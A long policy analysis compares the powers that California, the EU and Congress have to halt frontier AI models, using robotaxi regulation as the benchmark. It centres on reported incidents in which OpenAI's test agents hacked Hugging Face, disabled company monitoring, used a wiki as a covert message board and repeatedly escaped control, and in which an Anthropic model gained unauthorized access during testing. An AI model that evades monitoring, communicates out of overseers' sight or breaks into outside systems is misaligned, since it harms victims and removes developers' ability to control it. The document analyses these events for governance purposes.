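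The omission is a little surprising, because SB 53 lets the attorney general seek penalties when a large developer fails to follow its own published safety framework, and the state accuses OpenAI of exactly that. Bonta may have preferred the older law because it expressly allows injunctions and has well-developed case law. A claim that OpenAI failed to report the attack would be weaker, because the attack may fall outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. The definition covers deception of the developer, so it may better fit the conduct of the agents that disabled OpenAI's monitoring.

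### What other US laws could do

SB 53 carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. The penalties cover breaches of a safety framework, false statements about catastrophic risk, missing disclosures and failures to report incidents. Only the attorney general can sue to collect them. The penalty section does not authorize an order to halt training or withdraw a model, so a developer could pay the full penalty and keep training or offering the model.

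New York's law caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's law also leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general. Neither law was in force at the time of the July attack. Even once they are, officials who want to stop a model will have to persuade a court or reach a settlement.

#### The Federal Trade Commission

In July 2023 the FTC began investigating whether OpenAI had harmed consumers through false statements generated by ChatGPT or through poor data security. In September 2025 it ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they tested and monitored chatbots that act as companions. Neither inquiry required OpenAI to withdraw a model, because an FTC demand for information, like a state subpoena, only obliges the company to answer.

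If the FTC concludes that a company has deceived consumers, it can bring a case before its own administrative judge, go to federal court or negotiate a settlement. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but the fine for breaking an FTC order can exceed $50,000 per violation. The agency can also ask a federal judge for a preliminary injunction restricting a developer's testing. The judge could grant it if the testing was probably an unfair practice and stopping it served the public interest.

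The FTC has made a company delete AI models before. In 2021 Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, settled charges that it had misled users about face recognition and about deleting their photos. The settlement required it to delete the models it had built with those photos. Deletion is a more drastic remedy than suspension, but the FTC obtained it through a settlement, in a case about the data used to build the models. Ordering OpenAI to delete a model because of how it behaved in a test would go far beyond that.

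#### Private damages suits

Hugging Face could sue for the cost of investigating and repairing its systems. The federal anti-hacking law lets victims claim compensation only if the access was intentional. OpenAI told its agents to hack in a test, not to break into another company, so Hugging Face would have trouble proving that OpenAI intended the break-in. A negligence claim wouldn't require proof of intent, but Hugging Face would need to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused Hugging Face's losses.

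Hugging Face's customers would have a harder time winning compensation, because California courts often refuse it in negligence cases for purely financial losses, such as lost sales while a website is down. To get an injunction as well as money, private plaintiffs must show that they themselves face a real threat of further harm. Damages depend on what the victim lost, which may be small even when the incident reveals a much larger danger.

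| Legal route | Who starts it | What it would take to halt training, testing or release |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair competition and nuisance law | California's attorney general | A court order, before or after trial |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | Another legal claim, because SB 53's penalties are only financial |
| New York and Illinois laws | The state's attorney general, from 2027 | A court order or a settlement |
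| Federal consumer protection law | FTC | A court order, a final FTC order or a settlement |
| Damages suit | The injured person or company | An injunction in addition to damages |

### Six days, 22 days and 118 days

The California DMV restricted Waymo six days after the first of the November freeway incidents and suspended Cruise 22 days after its car dragged a pedestrian. Bonta sued OpenAI 130 days after the agents' first recorded activity in Hugging Face's logs, on 9 July, and 118 days after the company disclosed its role in the attack.

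California is responsible for part of that delay. Alabama announced its subpoena 40 days before California served the one announced in September, so Bonta's office could probably have moved faster. But the office also had to investigate disputed conduct inside a private company and draft a case that could survive in court, and four months is not slow for a lawsuit of this kind.

The more important difference is that Waymo had to take its driverless cars off California's freeways when the DMV's order took effect, while OpenAI could continue testing after Bonta sued.

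The slower procedure has some merit. OpenAI can challenge the evidence before a judge who works for neither side, while Waymo's case would go first to a DMV official, with the restriction already in force. If a regulator misunderstands a new technology, a quick order can do a lot of damage before anyone corrects it. This is a good reason to require prompt, independent review of emergency orders, but a weaker reason to rule them out, since the public bears the risk while the parties argue.

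### When a company withholds information

State officials accused both Cruise and OpenAI of withholding information from regulators. According to the DMV, Cruise described its crash without mentioning that the car had dragged the pedestrian. OpenAI told California roughly how often it had lost control of its agents but, according to the California Attorney General's Office, refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents. The state says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications.

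If both accusations are true, Cruise's conduct was arguably more misleading, because the DMV did not know that anything was missing from Cruise's account, whereas Bonta knows of dozens of incidents he has not been able to examine. OpenAI may also have legitimate reasons to redact some material, such as security details or information about other victims. OpenAI says it has shared information constructively.

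The consequences for the two companies differed far more than their conduct did. The DMV treated Cruise's omission as a ground for immediate suspension, and Cruise had to satisfy the agency before its driverless cars could return. It later paid about $2.1 million in public penalties over its reporting. OpenAI's alleged refusal became another allegation in a lawsuit. Bonta can ask a judge to enforce a subpoena, and the lawsuit allows him to demand documents and question witnesses under oath. OpenAI can contest those demands too, and keep testing while the judge decides.

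Two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The alleged incidents at RubyGems and DseWiki took place earlier, in May and June. The public therefore depends largely on OpenAI's own report for information about warning signs before the attack.

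### How large could the penalties be?

OpenAI's reported revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, or about $75,000 a minute. At that rate, SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation equals about 13 minutes of revenue, and the public penalties that Cruise paid equal about 28 minutes.

The total depends on what a court counts as a violation. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, and a single incident might involve one violation or thousands. The table gives illustrative maximums under several ways of counting. California has not put a total on its claim.

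| What counts as a violation | Maximum penalty | OpenAI's sales over the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 80 losses of control, under the Unfair Competition Law | $400,000 | 5 minutes |
| Each of 80 losses of control, if each also broke SB 53 | $80 million | 18 hours |
| Each of 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, under the Unfair Competition Law | $88 million | 19 hours |
| Each of one million people who saw a misleading statement, under the Unfair Competition Law | $5 billion | 46 days |

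OpenAI could therefore owe far more if a court counts misleading statements instead of attacks. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The courts counted each marketing communication as a violation and set the penalty for each at $1,250, half the maximum. A judge has wide discretion over the count and the amount, but must consider the seriousness of the conduct and the defendant's wealth. The state would need evidence of how many misleading communications OpenAI made or how many people they reached.

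Disgorgement, the surrender of gains from wrongful conduct, has no fixed maximum. It is difficult to calculate here because OpenAI never sold the research model that led the attack. The state could argue that the company saved money by spending too little on monitoring, or that it won customers through false assurances. OpenAI could answer that the disputed practices earned it no profit, so the two sides' estimates could differ widely.

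An injunction could matter more than any of these sums. A judge could require constant monitoring, outside inspections or proof that a test environment is secure before OpenAI runs another dangerous experiment. If the order barred some tests until OpenAI met those conditions, the company might fall behind competitors that could keep testing. OpenAI's own pause in September lasted less than a week, but a court order could last far longer, as Cruise's suspension did.

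## The European Union's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

Unlike Bonta, the European Commission does not need a judge's approval to act against a general-purpose model offered in the EU. The AI Act has imposed duties on developers of these models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. By early December it had used only its mildest power, asking companies for information.

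### From questions to withdrawal

The AI Office normally begins with informal talks about compliance and uses its formal powers if the talks are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. These powers range from requesting information to removing a model from the market.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission may ask a developer for the technical documents that the Act requires it to keep, and for anything else needed to check compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of the request, set a deadline and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer. Lawyers may reply on the developer's behalf, but the developer remains responsible for the answer.

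Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can also evaluate the model itself if the developer's answers are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. An alert from the Scientific Panel can prompt a risk investigation. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

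*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed procedural rules, lets the European Commission demand the weights, source code and every level of access that the developer's own staff have when evaluating a model. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the evaluators try.

Under Article 93, the Commission may request measures to reduce a systemic risk in the EU if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The Commission may also request that the developer restrict the supply of the model, or withdraw or recall it. The only written condition for these three steps is that they be "necessary and appropriate". The article does not expressly require an evaluation before them, but the Commission would find it hard to defend a withdrawal in court without one, or without explaining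 why a milder measure would have failed.

The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it requests a measure. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter without requesting the measure.

### Fines and emergency measures

A developer that refuses what the Act calls a "request" to withdraw a model risks a fine. Under Article 101, the maximum is 3 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, whereas SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. The Article 101 maximum also applies to breaking the Act's rules, misleading the Commission and refusing access to a model. In each case the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

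Even the maximum fine may not be enough to force a withdrawal. For a developer with steady revenue that earns a tenth of it in the EU, the fine would equal about 110 days of EU sales. If the developer expected a withdrawal to last longer than four months, it might find it cheaper to pay the fine and keep the model on the market. The Commission could probably fine it again for continuing to refuse. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which normally accumulate for each day of noncompliance, but it sets no rate for them.

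Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can generally inspect the evidence. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. That period restarts whenever the Commission takes a step in the investigation, up to a normal limit of ten years.

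The procedural rules also let the Commission act much faster if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It can then order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, it needs only a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight.

A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* gives developers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. Article 18 normally gives a company at least ten working days to comment before an authority acts. In an urgent case, the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards, much as the California DMV does.

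Developers may be able to challenge this emergency power. The AI Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention interim measures. The Commission created them in rules that the Act authorized it to write on "detailed arrangements" and "procedural safeguards". A developer could argue that removing a product from the market is more than a procedural arrangement. The Commission has not yet issued such an order.

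### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but the office also asked developers of the most powerful models how they handle systemic risk.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests. Most were not yet in informal talks with the AI Office. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave a similar explanation for leaving some developers out, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). A company left out of the first round may therefore have been under closer supervision than one that received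 a request.

On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used DseWiki, a wiki from Graz in Austria, as a message board. Two days later, the Commission said OpenAI had filed a report on the incident. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met its duty to report serious incidents without undue delay.

Regnier reminded the public on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen, the Commission had not previously publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. However, the Commission did not begin to use these powers against any model.

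In October the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing that summer. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

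Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Opening a case would start the procedure that can lead to a fine, but it would not establish that either company had broken the law. If the Commission opens the cases in January and does nothing else, both companies can keep offering their models in Europe. The Commission can also evaluate a model or request its withdrawal without opening a case.

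### What a withdrawal would do to three kinds of model

The Act defines withdrawal as preventing the supply of a product, and recall as getting the product back or disabling its use. Both definitions refer to AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, and the Act does not adapt them to the models inside those products. The practical effect of withdrawing or recalling a model depends on who holds its weights.

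#### A model on the developer's own computers

If a developer runs the model only on its own computers, it can comply quickly by refusing requests from European customers. Withdrawal and recall then have much the same effect, because nobody outside the company has a copy. The developer could also limit the change to one version or function, as the DMV limited its order against Waymo to freeways.

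European businesses that had built the model into their own products would have to find a replacement. Cornelißen advises software teams to prepare by making it easy to switch models. Some Europeans would probably keep using the original by disguising their location.

The developer could still sell the model outside the EU and use it internally. This seriously limits the EU's power if the danger comes from agents that attack other computers, because an agent running in the United States can break into a European company's servers even if no European can buy access to it. By contrast, a robotaxi operating in Arizona after losing its California permit cannot endanger people on California's roads.

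Models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Dawn, 2025). The developer of such a model could cite this grace period to resist a measure based on a breach of those duties.

#### A model that anyone can download

The Commission's power can apply to models that are given away. Supplying a model in the course of a commercial activity counts as making it available on the market even if it is free, according to the definition in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*. The Commission could therefore ask a developer to stop distributing a free model's weights in the EU. The developer would remove the files from its own site and ask hosts such as Hugging Face to do the same.

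Neither step would affect copies that people had already downloaded, because the developer has no control over them. Users can share those copies or alter them to remove safeguards. A company that substantially alters a model may become its legal provider, and the Commission would then have to deal with that company separately.

Withdrawing a downloadable model would still have some effect, because large cloud companies would probably stop offering it to European customers and fewer businesses would build new products on it. But withdrawal would do least against people who want to misuse the model, since they have no reason to delete their copies. The Commission's best opportunity to act on a downloadable model is before release, so its emergency power to keep a model off the market may be more useful than its power to recall one.

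#### An experimental model never placed on the EU market

The research model that led the attack on Hugging Face was never on the European market, so withdrawing it would have no effect. To prevent another attack, the Commission would have to make the company change how it tests its models, and lawyers disagree about whether it can do that under the Act.

The Act's wording favours the developers. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" before a model reaches the market or enters service. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape during development as putting it into service, according to Bot Mutiny's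 *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

An unnamed Commission official read the Act differently, telling Euronews that the Commission would not police testing as such, but that the Act would become enforceable if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Bot Mutiny reports that the attack on Hugging Face did affect customers in the EU. The official's position makes sense as policy, because an attack does the same harm to a European victim whether or not the model is finished. It is weaker as a reading of the law, because the exemption depends on whether the model had been released or put into service, not on whom it harmed.

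One of the Commission's better arguments is that the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and the agents reached real-world systems. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face.

A more promising approach starts from the models that OpenAI and Anthropic already sell in Europe. Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from the model's development as well as its release and use. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission would still have to connect the experiment to a model that the Act covers, which would be easier if the experimental model were an early version of a commercial one.

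The Act might also cover a model that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* argues that the Act covers a model once a company builds it into a system and puts that system into service, even if only the company's own staff use it. On this view, the Act could cover a model that writes code for a developer's European office, but would not cover one that the developer keeps exclusively for scientific research.

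Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Applicability of EU’s AI rulebook raises string of thorny questions* that practitioners were already asking in April 2025 how far the Act applied during development. OpenAI could also argue about timing, because its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, when the duties applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. The Commission would have a stronger case over anything the company did after 2 August, including its answers to the October request.

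### The Commission and the California DMV compared

| | Commission, ordinary measure | Commission, emergency measure | California DMV, immediate order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A measure must be "necessary and appropriate" | Urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act | An imminent hazard or, for a suspension, a misrepresentation about safety |
| Speed | No fixed timetable | Potentially immediate | Immediate |
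| Burden of proof | On the Commission | On the Commission, at a lower standard | On the DMV to state its grounds, then on the company to regain permission |
| Activity stopped | Supply of the model in the EU | Supply of the model in the EU | Driving in California, including tests |

The Commission can take emergency measures in fewer circumstances than the DMV can. It needs evidence of both danger and a breach of the Act, while the DMV could restrict Waymo's permit without deciding that the company had broken any rule. A developer that had followed the Act and still produced a dangerous model could resist an emergency measure. The Commission would then have to rely on its ordinary powers, which take longer if it evaluates the model first.

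In practice the Commission has been far slower than the DMV. By 6 December, 138 days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, the Commission was still reading the company's answers. Its enforcement powers took effect 12 days after the disclosure, and it was using them for the first time. It also had to question companies about experiments it had never approved.

Once the Commission acts, a developer's position is closer to Waymo's than to that of a defendant in an ordinary lawsuit. The developer can challenge the measure before the EU's courts, but the measure stays in force unless the judges suspend it. In the meantime, the developer must keep its model off the European market or risk a fine. Unlike Waymo, however, the developer has no permit to win back, so the Commission has to justify stopping it.

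The DMV and the Commission differ most in what they can stop. The DMV's order against Waymo also covers driverless tests, so the company cannot continue its driverless freeway trips by calling them experiments. The Commission's written powers are strongest over finished products, but both incidents it is examining happened during tests. The companies' European sales may give it practical leverage over those tests. OpenAI and Anthropic might accept binding commitments about how they contain experimental models to avoid a dispute over the models they sell, even if the Commission could not have ordered those changes directly.

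## Attempts to create stronger powers over frontier developers

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, weeks after the EU's AI Act became law. The bill would have let a court stop a dangerous model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Congress considered stronger powers in 2026 but had enacted none by early December, while the White House relied on voluntary agreements with developers.

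### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

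A developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Safety incidents included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. This definition fits the July attack on Hugging Face much better than SB 53's does. The shutdown duty might have helped less, because OpenAI learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it.

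The DMV can halt a robotaxi by order, but the bill would have given no state official that power over a model. The attorney general would have had to sue, and the bill expressly allowed a request for an injunction. Fines for the most serious violations could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, a first fine could have reached $50 million. The California Legislature's digest also describes a board with the power to approve regulations, and plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

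In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous, so the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He also said it did not account for whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

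A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. He therefore seems to have objected less to singling out large models than to SB 1047's requirements for their developers.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required before training | Not required |
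| Annual outside audit | Yes, from 2026 | No |
| Deadline for ordinary incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Injunction | Expressly available | Not mentioned in the penalty section |
| Maximum penalty | 10 to 30 per cent of training computing costs | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 also kept CalCompute and protection for whistleblowers. It dropped the parts of SB 1047 that could have kept a model from release.

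### Voluntary commitments to the White House

In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess new models before wider release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) called this a major shift from the administration's earlier hands-off approach. But sharing a model is voluntary, and the request applies only to models planned for release, so it did not cover the unreleased research model that led the July attack.

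On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a safety accord at the White House. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give oversight staff enough power to keep models from hacking other systems. Outside evaluators would assess the controls, and an independent committee of each company's board would review internal progress reports.

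These promises address the kind of failure that led to the July attack. However, the White House announced no way to enforce them (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). House Speaker Mike Johnson had spoken of "consequences" for companies that fall short (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*), but the accord came with no stated penalty.

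The signatories may still have taken on some legal risk. If a company publicly promises independent audits and does not arrange them, the FTC or a state attorney general could call the promise deceptive, much as Bonta does with OpenAI's earlier assurances. But a vague promise is harder to prove false, and the one-page document leaves much open to interpretation.

### Bills in Congress

On the day the companies signed the accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. Brian Schatz, the bill's co-sponsor, and Senator Andy Kim joined his request. Senator Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*), which blocked the request but doesn't show how the full Senate would have voted. The bill would set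 up an AI safety board in the Commerce Department and require developers to share new models with the government before release (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*). Fines would reach $250,000 per violation per day.

Cruz had been negotiating a separate AI bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that insiders considered it the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027.

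A draft Senate bill would have let the government block unsafe AI models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Negotiators were also discussing whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

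#### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act is the closest federal proposal to the DMV's emergency power. A bipartisan group in the House proposed it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). The bill would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model (Representative Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). It would therefore cover an unreleased research model, which the European Commission's powers may not cover.

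The secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too immediate. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order.

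A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days. The secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. The DMV's suspension of Cruise had no expiry date and lasted more than 13 months. To keep a model idle for that long, the secretary would have to renew the final order at least four times.

The secretary would also need much stronger grounds than the DMV. An order requires an "imminent catastrophic risk". Representative Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the thresholds for such a risk as 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, which are nearly the same as those in SB 53. The DMV, by contrast, can act to prevent a single severe injury. After the July attack, the secretary would have had to show that further testing might soon cause a catastrophe.

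The penalty for breaking an order could be up to $10 million a day, which is a little over two hours of OpenAI's revenue at the rate reported for the third quarter of 2026. A willful violation could also bring up to ten years in prison, which would deter executives more than the financial penalty.

The bill would override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier developers, including SB 53. It would not affect general laws, so Bonta could probably still bring a case like the one against OpenAI. But it would make the emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

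#### Other bills and their prospects

The AI Kill Switch Act would also allow emergency shutdown orders. *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from Representative Lieu's office, says the bill would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal testing programme. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and could not release a covered model unless they complied, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In September the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

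A separate July bill, published by Senator Warner's office (2026), would give the government access to models for testing before release. The National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency, would have 21 days to test them. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* notes that release would not depend on the agency finishing its tests, and that the bill has no procedure for resolving disagreements over the results.

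| Bill | Main power | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Up to $10 million a day for breaking an order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Order an emergency shutdown | Up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Prohibit release unless the developer joins federal testing | At least $1 million a day |
| Warner's July bill | Test models before release, without a power to block them | At least $100,000 a day |
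| Schatz-Warner bill | Require developers to share models before release, and create an AI safety board | Up to $250,000 per violation per day |

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). None of the bills in the table had become law by early December, after the November elections. Any that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

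### The case for self-regulation

Supporters of self-regulation worry that strict rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. Basu reports that Trump has made American dominance in AI central to his legacy and promised not to "stifle" the technology. The concern is reasonable if a regulator halts all training at one company while its competitors continue, but weaker if the regulator stops only one dangerous experiment. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that the race itself leads to unsafe decisions, and that the public suffers the consequences.

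The technology also changes faster than Congress can legislate. Johnson said progress in AI had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of an earlier House task force, according to Duball. That is a good argument for keeping technical details out of a statute, but Congress could still give an agency a general power to act on danger and let it update the details. The DMV's definition of an imminent hazard, for example, doesn't mention any particular software.

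Trump appealed to developers' expertise, telling reporters that it was "very hard" for outsiders to examine such complex models. Developers know their own models best, but they also have commercial reasons to discount what they know. On the day of the accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

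Two weeks earlier, the advocacy group ARI and other organizations had written to Senate leaders to ask for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). They argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose. Their letter only partly answers the expertise argument, because an agency would still need people who can interpret those disclosures.

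OpenAI has lobbied Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Trump's opposition to regulation has been a greater obstacle than opposition from developers. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that he remained opposed and that Congress had no consensus.

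### Would robotaxi powers work on AI?

#### A licence

Just as California requires permits to test and deploy robotaxis, an AI licensing system could require developers to get permission to train a model above a certain size, test it on dangerous tasks and release it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a similar system to the Senate in May 2023, with a new agency that would license the most capable models and could take a licence away. In late 2024, five senators proposed an office to ensure evaluations before release, modelled on the government's security reviews of foreign investment (Senator Hassan's office's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*).

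The FRONTIER Act would bar a large developer from building or operating a frontier model unless it filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. This registration requirement resembles a licence but is much weaker, because the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the safety of the model.

To decide on a licence, a regulator would need to know whether a model was safe enough for its next stage, but the methods for judging this are still immature. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposal for federal rules and found that its risk evaluations and outside audits relied on methods that did not yet exist.

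The DMV partly avoids this problem by making the company argue in a safety case that its vehicles are safe. An AI regulator could do the same for dangerous tests, asking how the developer would keep the model off the internet, who would watch it and how they would stop it. Those questions are easier to answer than whether a model will ever cause serious harm.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in 2023 that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. They argued that more people can build capable models without permission as training gets cheaper, and that licences could concentrate AI in a few large companies. The first objection is weaker against a licence for the largest developers' experiments, since few others can afford experiments that large. The second is harder to answer, because an established company can pay for lawyers and safety staff much more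 easily than a new one.

#### A partial restriction

The equivalent of Waymo's freeway ban would be an order banning one type of internal test. For example, a regulator could bar OpenAI from testing its models' hacking skills in any environment connected to the internet, while letting it continue other research and sell its products. The FRONTIER Act would permit such an order because it would let the secretary limit a restriction to particular purposes or to tests without specified safeguards.

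The regulator would need a list of the developer's experiments and a good idea of what had gone wrong. If OpenAI's later explanation is right and its models resorted to misaligned strategies, a ban on badly isolated test environments would leave much of the danger in place.

A ban on tests would also be harder to enforce than a ban on driving on certain roads. Anyone can see a driverless Waymo on a freeway, but a forbidden test in a data centre looks like any other computing job. Inspectors would need access to the developer's logs and computing records, and whistleblower protections would matter more than they do for robotaxis.

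#### A compulsory incident report

Frontier developers in California must already report some incidents, but few that cause no injury. The FRONTIER Act would extend reporting nationally. The sponsors' summary lists loss of control as reportable even if no one is injured, so the July attack would probably have qualified. The developer would have 72 hours to report, down from 15 days in an earlier House draft, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Members of the public could also submit reports, which would help when the victim notices an attack before the developer does.

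The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), from Representative Moran's office, would have the government designate which developers must report, much as NHTSA names the companies covered by its crash order. Officials would set the thresholds by regulation, so they could add a small company with a dangerous model without a new law.

To learn much from these reports, a regulator would need logs showing what the model did, which safeguards failed and how long the developer took to notice. It would also need the number of comparable tests to calculate an incident rate.

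Developers worry about handing over so much information. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry opposition to the data-sharing and audit requirements in the earlier House draft. A detailed report could show an attacker how to get past a company's defences. The FRONTIER Act would keep reports confidential and share them only with officials who need them, but a government database of such weaknesses would attract attackers.

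Under the bill, the government could learn about an incident and still have limited power to act on it. After an escape that harmed nobody, it could order a very large developer to obtain a new outside assessment, but it might lack the grounds for an emergency order to stop the tests.

#### An independent investigation board

An AI counterpart of the National Transportation Safety Board would investigate serious incidents and publish their causes but would not punish anyone. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board along these lines in 2017. After the July attack, such a board could have set the scope of the outside review instead of leaving that to OpenAI.

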